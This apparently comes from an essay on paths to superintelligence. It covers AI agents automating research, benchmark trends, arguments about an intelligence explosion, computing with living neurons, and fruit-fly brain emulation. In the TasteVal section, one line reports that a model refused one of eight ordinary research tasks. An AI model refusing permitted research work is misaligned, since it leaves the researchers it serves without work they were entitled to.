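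OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

The success rates depend heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a 29% success rate for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

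Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, so the success rate doesn't come from a fixed set of tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. These changes could bias the success rate in either direction. People who learn what agents are good at will give them more of it, which raises the rate, but people who come to trust agents may also give them harder work, which would lower it.

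Uneven abilities limit how much AI can speed up a whole project. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, the project goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If AI does 80% of the work in a research project ten times as fast, the project speeds up 3.6-fold. Even if that 80% took no time at all, the speedup would be only fivefold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects hard-to-automate tasks to limit the speedup in this way, as they take up a growing share of researchers' time. Computing power for experiments could also limit it.

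The researchers find the agents useful. When they were asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, their median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

The most relevant evidence on who will find the missing ideas is a handful of interviews in which OpenAI researchers said where their ideas came from. Pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, according to Infobae. They said they developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that Codex had identified key insights. Another had the main idea himself, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and in safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. People remember credit imperfectly,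 but the interviews suggest that AI had begun to contribute ideas as well as labour.

### A test of research judgement

OpenAI's researchers complained that agents lack "research taste", the judgement to know which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of this ability separately from programming skill. The model being tested only proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs each experiment on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and each attempt gets at most 40 hours of chip time.

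Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts tried each task, using the same coding AI, and the best attempt became the human standard. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time and a model reaches the same score in 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead over the experts could be small. It refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing it with the experts on the other seven gives nearly the same multiplier.

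Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. But the quality of their final results, measured against the expert's, has doubled only about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. Models are therefore getting much quicker at reaching results an expert can reach, but improving more slowly at going beyond them. A missing idea is one that no expert has found, so the slower trend is more informative about whether AI could find it.

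The test also gives models the problem to solve, while much of a research leader's job is to choose the problem. The tasks are easy to check and give quick feedback, but an idea for a better model may need a huge training run before anyone knows whether it works.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a published forecasting model to see what would follow if the trend carried over to real AI research. The model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and it uses the faster of the two trends.

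### Has AI research sped up?

If AI were greatly speeding up research, models should be improving faster. METR examined whether this was happening at Anthropic in a November 2026 report. According to Salvaggio's summary in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would have in two years at the earlier pace. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. By that estimate, progress without AI's help would have been 1.2 times the earlier rate instead of twice it, so AI made progress about two-thirds faster.

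Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, shortly before selling shares to the public. Anthropic said publishing that evidence might help competitors. The report also uses Anthropic's index of ability instead of the public one from Epoch AI.

OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI itself estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, but the two periods overlap, which would hide part of any acceleration.

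### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and may one day do so without people. He doubts this will lead to runaway growth. He estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

If r is the size of each gain relative to the one before, gains sustain themselves only when r is at least 1. In Chalmers's example of diminishing gains, r is a half. If r is between 0.1 and 0.2, as Naam's estimate would suggest, an initial 10% improvement leads to a total improvement of only about 11% to 13%. AI would keep improving, but mostly because people kept adding money, chips and ideas.

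Naam draws partly on OpenAI's September report on its own research. In the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's agents finished without help only 86% of tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could finish with 80% reliability were those that take a person about 15 minutes, whereas benchmarks implied about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naam also cites an Anthropic chart in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

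Naam's other reasons, listed in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, are that each increase in AI ability should speed up research less than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from a model in which ideas get harder to find. Unlike Naam, they see AI progress accelerating, but they find that each unit of progress now costs more.

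Naam's data on autonomy are strong evidence that AI cannot yet run a research programme alone. They are weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up research, because an agent that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save its supervisor hours of work. His task data also stop in July, and success on tasks of two to four hours had doubled between March and October. METR's estimate is more direct evidence about speed, but outsiders cannot check it.

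Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, gives a different reply. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. In both fields an AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times. The comparison works well for small experiments like those in TasteVal, but less well for ideas whose value shows only at full scale, because a proof checker is fast and costs little to run, while a training run can take months.

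Forecasters have moved towards Patel's view. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that many shortened their timelines after the METR report. He puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns against treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and says that many of the forecasters were only making up for having changed their minds too slowly before.

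Superintelligence doesn't require an intelligence explosion, because steady growth that continues for long enough also reaches it. *Against the singularity hypothesis* separates the claim that AI systems' intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate through self-improvement from the claim that this growth will cause a break in human history. Noahpinion predicts that the current pace will make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, with or without an explosion. If Naam is right about feedback but progress stays rapid, superintelligence might still come from people and AI working together.

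### Large teams of agents

Self-improvement is one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe:

- **Scaling:** developers keep adding computing power, data and larger models.
- **New paradigms:** researchers find a different architecture or way of training.
- **Groups of agents:** many AGI systems together achieve what none could alone.
- **Recursive improvement:** AI builds better AI, which builds better AI again.

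The four routes can run in parallel, and progress on one may speed up another. They all start from AGI, which the systems of late 2026 have not clearly reached. But Genewein and colleagues also suggest that AI below the level of AGI could help researchers find whatever today's neural networks lack.

The case for groups begins with the ease of copying software. Training a human researcher takes years, while a company that has one artificial researcher can run 20 within hours by moving computing power from other work. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available to AI, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows about tenfold a year:

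$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 \approx 11$$

Yearly gains in computing per dollar, spending on hardware and the efficiency of algorithms could together increase the number of artificial researchers tenfold each year. Keeping chips improving at the pace of Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. At the tenfold rate, the number of artificial researchers could grow 18-fold in little more than a year.

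Patel adds that each one would work about ten times as fast as a person, day and night. Working all 168 hours of the week at that speed, it would do about 42 times as much as a person working 40 hours, close to his figure of 50.

But adding agents doesn't shorten every project. As Jaffe and Sherburn note, a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while more chips only allow more experiments in each round. If a project needs twelve rounds of experiments that each take a month, a thousand agents still need a year. They also have to coordinate, and the number of pairs rises from 45 with ten agents to 499,500 with a thousand. A group of AIs may handle this better than a company does, because one central agent could exchange information with every other agent directly instead of going through layers of managers.

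Human organisations also benefit from specialisation. The copies in a group have the same training and may make the same mistakes, and Genewein and colleagues say that today's groups often gain more from working in parallel than from dividing up expertise. It is an open question whether copies of one model can collectively be much smarter than the model itself. According to Noahpinion's summary, Naam argues in a follow-up essay that agent swarms are less effective than many people believe.

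### The obstacles that DeepMind names

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible obstacles and something that might counter each one. They do not claim to know which would only slow progress and which would stop it.

| Obstacle | Why it might slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Too little new high-quality data | Synthetic data, simulations, learning from interaction |
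| Resource demand | Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency |
| Limits of neural networks | Large pretrained networks may never reach AGI | New methods, which AI may help to find |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Cheap artificial researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | AI trained on human concepts may not form new ones | Learning from the world, groups of agents |
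| Evaluation problem | No scalable test of general ability above human level | AI that helps to build and run tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or a public backlash lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

The abstraction barrier is a version of Yuan Cao's worry about new concepts. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and the tools of calculus. But physicists took more than two centuries to get from Newton to Einstein, and they had telescopes and laboratories. A fairer test would let many copies of the model run experiments and build on each other's results, for as long as the experiments required.

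The difficulty of evaluation is a more immediate threat to self-improvement, because every loop needs a way to tell whether the new system is better than the old one. In mathematics, proof checkers provide one. Each task in TasteVal has a numerical score, and the best possible solution would score far better than the experts. Nobody has a comparable score for running a company well or advising a government, where results take years to appear and people disagree about what counts as success. An AI research team could improve whatever its tests measure and make little progress on the rest, which would widen the gap between its mathematical ability and its judgement.

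## Computers that use living neurons

Everything AI achieved in 2026 was done by systems running on silicon chips. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence also allowed for an intellect made of cultured brain tissue. A few laboratories and companies now compute with such tissue on a small scale, hoping to exploit the brain's ability to learn from few examples and run on about 20 watts.

In 2023 a group centred on Johns Hopkins University, including Lena Smirnova and Thomas Hartung, set out a research programme called **organoid intelligence**. A **brain organoid** is a small three-dimensional cluster of brain cells grown from stem cells. According to *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces*, the programme's supporters expect organoids to handle increasingly complex tasks, keep learning indefinitely and use little energy.

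### From stem cells to a game controller

The first commercial computer of this kind is the CL1, which the Melbourne company Cortical Labs began shipping in 2025. Jacobs, in *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*, describes how the company makes its neurons. The whole process, for a CL1 or a similar system, runs roughly as follows:

1. Technicians take skin or blood cells from an adult donor, reprogram them into stem cells, and turn those into neurons of the cortex, the brain's outer layer.
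2. The neurons grow into a flat layer or an organoid, which sits on a **multielectrode array**, a chip with many tiny electrical contacts.
3. Software translates the input, such as the position of a ball in a video game, into electrical pulses at particular electrodes.
4. The pulses make some neurons fire, these make others fire, and the electrodes record the activity.
5. Software decodes the activity into an output. For example, it may compare the firing in two regions and move a paddle up or down depending on which is more active.
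6. The system sends further pulses that depend on how well the output worked, and these change how the neurons fire next time.

The last step is the hardest because nobody can read or set the strength of every connection in a living culture, as a training program does with the weights of an artificial network. Researchers instead have to find pulses that make the cells change their own connections in a useful way. Some skip this step and train only the decoding software.

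### Training the tissue

Researchers had connected cultured neurons to robots and a simulated aircraft long before the CL1, as *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* recounts. The best-known experiment, DishBrain, connected flat cultures of about 800,000 mouse cells or a million human cells to a simple version of the arcade game Pong (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*).

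Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the culture. Which electrode pulsed represented the ball's height, and the pulse rate, between 4 and 40 a second, represented its distance. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same short burst. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of random pulses and the ball restarted in a random direction. The design came from the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to make what they sense more predictable. If the theory is right, the neurons should gradually adopt firing patterns that make the paddle hit the ball, because hits prevent the random pulses.

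Each session lasted 20 minutes. Both kinds of culture had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than in the first five. The researchers saw no such improvement when random noise moved the paddle, when the dish contained no cells, or when the culture received no information about the ball. The human cultures began worse than most of the controls, so part of their improvement was a recovery from a bad start, but they finished ahead of every control.

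A second experiment varied the feedback after a miss. Some cultures got random pulses, some got silence, and for others the ball bounced and play went on. Only the cultures that got random pulses improved significantly. This is better evidence of learning than the scores alone, because all three groups received information about the ball. But the learning did not reliably last from one session to the next.

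Thirty scientists disputed the paper's claim that a single layer of neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour, in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). The DishBrain team replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) that it had used "sentience" in a modest technical sense, for a system that responds adaptively to what it senses. The team also proposed that papers in the field include glossaries. Its reply clarifies the word but gives little help in interpreting the Pong results. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre (2022) that the results were "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

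Even a non-living material can get better at Pong. Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi connected the game to a water-filled gel in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory* (2024). Electric fields at the ball's position attracted ions, which were slow to spread out again, and software placed the paddle where the ions were most concentrated. Over 21 runs, the average rally rose from 4.3 hits to 5.1, and the hit rate in the middle of the screen rose from 50% to 60%. The gel kept a trace of where the ball had been, which was enough to improve its play. A rising score therefore doesn't show that a system has learned in the way an animal does.

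Balancing a pole on a moving cart is a better test, because keeping the pole upright takes more than a record of where it has been. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, reports an attempt at this with 16 mouse organoids and a simulated cart and pole. The researchers picked two neurons to receive the pole's angle and two to control the cart, preferring pairs with strong connections. When an organoid's recent attempts got worse, software stimulated other neurons after the pole fell. A reinforcement learning program chose which ones, based on which earlier choices had been followed by improvement.

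With this coaching, the organoids reached the required standard in 22.8% of the 15-minute training periods, compared with 4.4% when the software chose the neurons at random and 2.3% without any training pulses. UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), reports 46% for coached organoids and 4.5% for random training. But according to the University of California's *Organoid Training System and Methods*, rates above 45% came from separate experiments that used coaching in every period. The 22.8% and 4.4% are a fairer comparison because they come from experiments that alternated between methods.

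After 45 minutes of rest, the organoids lost their improvement. They also needed a conventional program to find the useful pulses, and such a program can learn to balance the pole without any tissue. The experiment shows that researchers can steer living tissue towards a goal, which is valuable for studying the brain, but the tissue did not balance the pole better than software.

Cortical Labs has since posted a video of a CL1 playing Doom, a shooting game from 1993. The CL1 used about 200,000 neurons, according to Info San Pedro's *Crean una computadora con neuronas humanas vivas que aprendió a jugar Doom*. Doom is much more complicated than Pong, but a demonstration is weaker evidence than an experiment with control groups. The software that encodes the game for the neurons and decodes their firing can account for part of the performance.

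### Training only the software

In **reservoir computing**, researchers feed signals into a complicated system, the reservoir, and train only a simple program that reads its response. If **r** is the list of firing rates that the electrodes record, the program computes

$$\hat{y} = W\mathbf{r} + b$$

and training adjusts only the numbers in W and b. This is quick because the program is just a weighted sum.

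The reservoir makes the weighted sum more powerful. Suppose the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is on, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of the two inputs gives the right answer in all four cases. But if a neuron z in the reservoir fires only when both inputs are on, then x₁ + x₂ − 2z is always right. The neurons also stay active for a short time after a signal, so the program can use what came before, which helps with speech.

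In 2023, Cai and colleagues introduced Brainoware, which used a human brain organoid as the reservoir (*Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*). They converted recordings of Japanese vowels into pulses and trained software to identify the speaker from the organoid's response. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* gives the accuracy as 78.0%, plus or minus 5.2 points. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* reports that accuracy started at about 51% and that the organoid's connections changed. The tissue may therefore have adapted as well as the software.

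Nonliving systems can also serve as reservoirs. Strong and colleagues mention ripples in water that help to analyse images and chemical reactors that work as logic gates. The organoid's 78% accuracy shows that its responses are varied and repeatable enough for software to use. But to justify using living tissue, the organoid would have to beat a simulated reservoir that needs little computing power and has the same readout program.

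Sasitharan Balasubramaniam's laboratory at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln used a CL1 as a reservoir to play the racing game Mario Kart. Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri* reports that training took a few minutes, whereas training the neurons themselves could take days. In unpublished follow-up work, the system could still play Mario Kart after learning other tasks. This is less notable than it would be if the tissue stored the skill, because the software can keep a separate set of weights for each game and the neurons only have to keep responding in much the same way.

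Other results also mainly involve reading signals out of tissue. *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* used organoids to process signals from an artificial fingertip, and its later version says the experiment did not directly test learning. The Johns Hopkins group has looked for learning in the tissue itself. A paper by Smirnova, cited in *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026), reports that human organoids show the building blocks needed for basic learning and memory. Organoids need these before they can learn a task, so this result is at an earlier stage than balancing a pole.

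### Do cultures need fewer examples?

Cortical Labs says on its website that its neurons need "minimal energy and training data" to master complex tasks. The most direct evidence about data comes from *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the company and several universities. A culture of neurons plays about 69 rallies of Pong in 20 minutes, so the researchers gave three standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms 70 rallies each. The cultures did better than the algorithms on several measures.

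The comparison is reasonable for a robot that has to learn in real time. But these algorithms start with random weights and normally train on far more than 70 rallies, which software can play very quickly. The study doesn't show which system would be better after 7,000 rallies. A culture that forgets between sessions might gain little from the extra practice, whereas DeepMind's algorithms mastered Pong years ago, according to Scientific American.

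Supporters also point out that a biological neuron does more than an artificial one. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which an artificial network needed five to eight hidden layers to imitate a single neuron from the human cortex. Counting neurons therefore understates what a culture could compute. This research doesn't show that the culture will learn quickly, since a layer of neurons in a dish lacks most of the structure that evolution gave the brain.

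If researchers worked out how neurons learn from so few examples, programmers might be able to use the same rule on silicon, a possibility Khajehnejad and colleagues mention. That would help with one of AI's main weaknesses, its need for many examples, without requiring a large computer made of cells.

### Counting the energy

One CL1 uses more power than a whole human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Jacobs reports that a rack of 30 units draws 850 to 1,000 watts, or about 30 watts per unit. Besides neurons, a CL1 needs electronics and a life-support system that controls temperature and gases and removes waste. People who argue that these computers use little energy usually compare a brain with a data centre, which leaves out this equipment.

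Sources disagree about how many neurons a unit contains. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) gives 200,000 for each of the 20 units in a rack at the National University of Singapore, while IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 16 million for the whole rack, or 800,000 each. A human brain uses

$$\frac{20\ \text{watts}}{86\ \text{billion neurons}} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{-10}\ \text{watts per neuron}$$

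At that rate, the cells in a CL1 need between 0.05 and 0.2 milliwatts. Nearly all of the 30 watts goes to the equipment around them, so the neurons' efficiency hardly affects the total.

Matching the brain's number of neurons would take about 110,000 to 430,000 units, which would draw 3 to 13 megawatts, far less than the gigawatt that the largest AI data centres approach. At the $20,000 a unit that Jacobs gives for rack orders, they would cost roughly $2 billion to $9 billion, which a large AI company could afford. A larger system could reduce these figures by sharing its pumps, heaters and processors among more cells. But the units would hold hundreds of thousands of separate cultures joined by cables, and nobody knows how to make them work as one brain.

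A useful energy comparison would measure how much power two systems need to do the same job equally well. Nexithon Technologies says nobody has published such a benchmark for the CL1. For Pong, silicon would probably use less power, because a small artificial network that plays the game can run on a chip that uses less than a watt.

### Oxygen, lifespan and wiring

Estimates of the number of neurons in an organoid differ widely. *Assessing the Utility of Organoid Intelligence* (Nestor and Wilson, 2025) gives 100,000 to 200,000, while UC Santa Cruz says that an organoid smaller than a peppercorn can contain several million. A human brain has 86 billion, nearly 30,000 times as many as even an organoid with three million.

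Making an organoid bigger is difficult because it has no blood vessels. Oxygen has to seep in from the surface, and the cells near the surface use it up before it reaches the middle. For a ball of tissue, the largest radius at which some oxygen still reaches the centre is

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{6Dc}{q}}$$

where D measures how fast oxygen spreads through the tissue, c is its concentration at the surface and q is the rate at which the cells consume it. Typical values are 2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres a second for D and 0.2 moles per cubic metre for c. If the cells used oxygen as fast as an adult brain does, about 0.026 moles per cubic metre a second, R would be only 0.3 millimetres. Young tissue uses less, so organoids can grow somewhat larger. But doubling the radius takes four times as much oxygen at the surface, so large organoids will need artificial blood vessels. Nestor and Wilson describe work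 on these as still at an early stage.

A flat culture avoids the oxygen problem, but its cells can form far fewer kinds of connections than cells in a three-dimensional brain. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that DishBrain's structure was extremely simple even compared with the brains of small animals.

The cells in a CL1 stay active for up to six months. In the DishBrain experiments, one method of growing human neurons took about 80 days to produce a usable culture. Organoids can last longer, and *Model systems for emulating human tissue and physiology in psychiatric research* describes extensive electrical activity at 12 months. But when a culture dies, whatever it had learned is lost, because nobody can copy all its connections into another culture. A language model's weights are easy to copy, so software can accumulate improvements in a way that living tissue so far cannot.

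No two cultures grow in exactly the same way. In the DishBrain experiments, when activity was too uneven between the two regions that moved the paddle, the culture performed no better than the controls. Manufacturers can make millions of nearly identical copies of a chip, but a developer who uses living neurons may have to adjust the software for each culture.

The electrodes limit how much information can pass between neurons and software. A CL1 has 59 of them, or one for every 3,400 neurons if the unit contains 200,000. If each electrode carried a separate yes-or-no signal 200 times a second, about as fast as a neuron can fire, the total would be about 12,000 bits a second, slower than many dial-up modems of the 1990s. Other arrays have more electrodes, such as the one in DishBrain, which recorded from 1,024 channels. In an organoid, a flat array touches only the neurons at the surface.

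These problems explain why even supporters see advantages in silicon. Patel and colleagues, who include two Cortical Labs researchers, say that neuromorphic chips currently scale better and are more robust than living tissue. These silicon chips send signals in spikes, as neurons do, and can save energy by working only when a signal arrives.

### How far this is from superintelligence

None of the groups described here presents living neurons as a route to superintelligence. Kagan and colleagues come closest, writing that general intelligence based on living neurons might in theory arrive before AGI because biological systems are so efficient, and that hybrid systems might outperform silicon. Nexithon Technologies describes a narrower goal of having the Singapore rack take over part of AI's work at lower power. David Haussler, a leader of the Santa Cruz team, says the team wants to understand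 the brain and treat disease, not replace computers.

Matching the human brain in a few basic respects would already take very large improvements:

| | Today | Human brain | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in one unit | 200,000 to 800,000 (CL1) | 86 billion | 110,000 to 430,000 times |
| Power per neuron, including equipment | 35 to 170 millionths of a watt (CL1) | 0.23 billionths of a watt | 150,000 to 700,000 times |
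| Lifespan | 6 months (CL1) | about 80 years | 160 times |
| How long training lasts | under 45 minutes (pole-balancing organoids) | years | over 10,000 times to reach one year |

Some of these matter less than others, because a useful system could use more power than a brain, and software could store some of what the neurons learn. But reaching every figure in the table would only produce a brain-sized piece of tissue. That tissue would also need the right structure and training to be as intelligent as a person, and it would need something more to surpass a person.

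No one has a scaling law for living tissue, which would show how much better a culture performs with ten times as many neurons. Cortical Labs has started to connect its machines into a 15-unit system called HIVE. *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that early experiments suggest HIVE could outperform conventional AI at certain tasks. At 800,000 neurons a unit, HIVE would have 12 million, about a sixth as many as a mouse. Testing one, five and fifteen units on the same task would show whether adding neurons helps. *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence* (2026) proposes a general design for combining living and artificial networks, and it also treats the computational advantages of doing so as conditional.

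Ethical concerns may limit the size of the tissue before engineering does. In the DishBrain paper, "sentience" meant only responsiveness, but as *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* explains, others use the word for experiences that feel good or bad. Nestor and Wilson think that today's organoids lack the structure for sentience in any strong sense, and worry that premature rules would hold back useful medical research. But they are describing small, disorganised tissue without senses or a body. Larger organoids with blood vessels, several brain regions and lasting memories would be more useful as computers, but it would be harder to rule out that they could suffer. Haussler says that using organoids to replace computers would raise serious ethical issues, especially if the cells were human.

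## Brain emulation and brain implants

Whole brain emulation would scan a particular brain in detail and reproduce its structure in software on ordinary chips. Growing more neurons in a dish would not give them that structure. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a plan for emulating a brain, written after a workshop in Oxford with neuroscientists and computing experts.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which only has to match the outward results. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If you asked the model about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory, if the writer still had it.

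### Scan, translate, run

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into three stages:

1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into very thin sections and photograph each one under a microscope, finely enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres.
2. **Translate.** Software lines up the images, traces each neuron from section to section, finds the synapses and estimates how each part behaves. This produces a database of parts and connections, with equations for how they change from moment to moment.
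3. **Run.** A computer applies those equations over and over, while a simulated body or a robot supplies the senses and carries out the movements.

Brain emulation requires understanding how the brain's small parts behave, but not how the brain thinks. Similarly, a scribe can copy a book in a language he can't read if he knows which marks matter.

The main uncertainty is how much of the brain's detail an emulation must reproduce. Emulation is feasible only if details below some size make no difference, a condition that Sandberg and Bostrom call **scale separation**. A programmer can emulate an old computer by reproducing its bits, without simulating the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, so predicting the large swirls requires simulating the small ones too. Most of the workshop's participants expected the brain's scale separation to occur somewhere between the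 level of a network of simple spiking neurons and that of a model that also tracks ion channels and chemical concentrations.

### A fruit fly in software

The largest complete wiring diagrams, or **connectomes**, are of fruit flies. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) describes one published in 2024. It covers a female's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. A newer map of a male's brain and nerve cord has more than 166,000 neurons and took about ten years, according to *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (2026). That article gives 125 million connections, while International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* gives more than 300 million, so the two may be counting different things.

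To turn the female's map into a working model, Philip Shiu, Kristin Scott and colleagues at Berkeley gave every neuron the same simple equation:

$$\tau\,\frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + I(t)$$

V is the neuron's voltage, which leaks back to a resting level V_rest over a time set by τ, and I is the input from other neurons. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. The neuron then excites or inhibits every neuron it connects to, with a stronger effect on those it shares more synapses with. Whether it excites or inhibits depends on which chemical it releases, which software predicted from the microscope images. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube.

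In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, and released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, cleaning itself and eating. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited system. The Berkeley model influences the body through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. The virtual fly's vision has little effect on what it does.

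In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of how much the wiring contributes. They modelled 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord, using the Berkeley settings and no training. A simulated fly with this network reached 95% of 32 odour sources behind walls in nine arenas. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number and type for each neuron, the fly reached only 18%. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, it reached 2%.

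The real wiring and the sensory feedback were therefore both essential. But the researchers had to choose the rule that converts neural activity into steps, and under their rule, activity that would turn a real fly towards one side turned the simulated fly away from it.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew from real flies. Only seven met the standard the team had written down in advance, and the failures help show what the map lacks. For example, the signal for an escape jump never reached the motor neuron that triggers the jump. In a real fly, the signal crosses an electrical junction, which the map doesn't record. The signal got through once the researchers added a substitute for the junction by hand.

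The model also responded unrealistically to smell. An odour activated 68% of the neurons in a region where it would activate 5 to 10% in a real fly. Part of the cause was that the software had misidentified the chemical released by a pair of large cells, so in the model they excited this region instead of quieting it. Silencing one of them lowered the figure only to 61%. To get a realistic response, the researchers had to cut the strength of another class of synapses to 15% of what the map implied.

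A connectome also omits how synapses change with learning and how hunger or hormones alter a circuit. Researchers can fill some of these gaps by recording living neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. In the worm *C. elegans*, the record is about half of its 302 neurons. In mice, it is about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain, and physical limits may rule out a complete recording in any mammal.

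They propose working out in small animals how a neuron's behaviour depends on its structure and molecules, then applying this knowledge to larger brains, which scientists can scan after death but can't record in full. Texas Public Radio's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026) reports that the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia is studying *Danionella*, a tiny fish with see-through skin and no top to its skull. Researchers hope to map every connection in its brain and watch all its neurons fire.

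### Turing's Wager

An old argument suggests that nobody will find the right model of the brain in a reasonable time. In 1950 Alan Turing described a short program he had written for a computer at the University of Manchester. The program took in one number and gave back another, and Turing defied anyone to work out from its answers what it was doing, even in a thousand years. *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager* (Thwaites, Soltan et al., 2017) applies this challenge to the brain, which has tens of thousands of inputs and performs far more complicated calculations than Turing's program.

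The difficulty is the number of possible programs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, programs that are only 1,000 bits long, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

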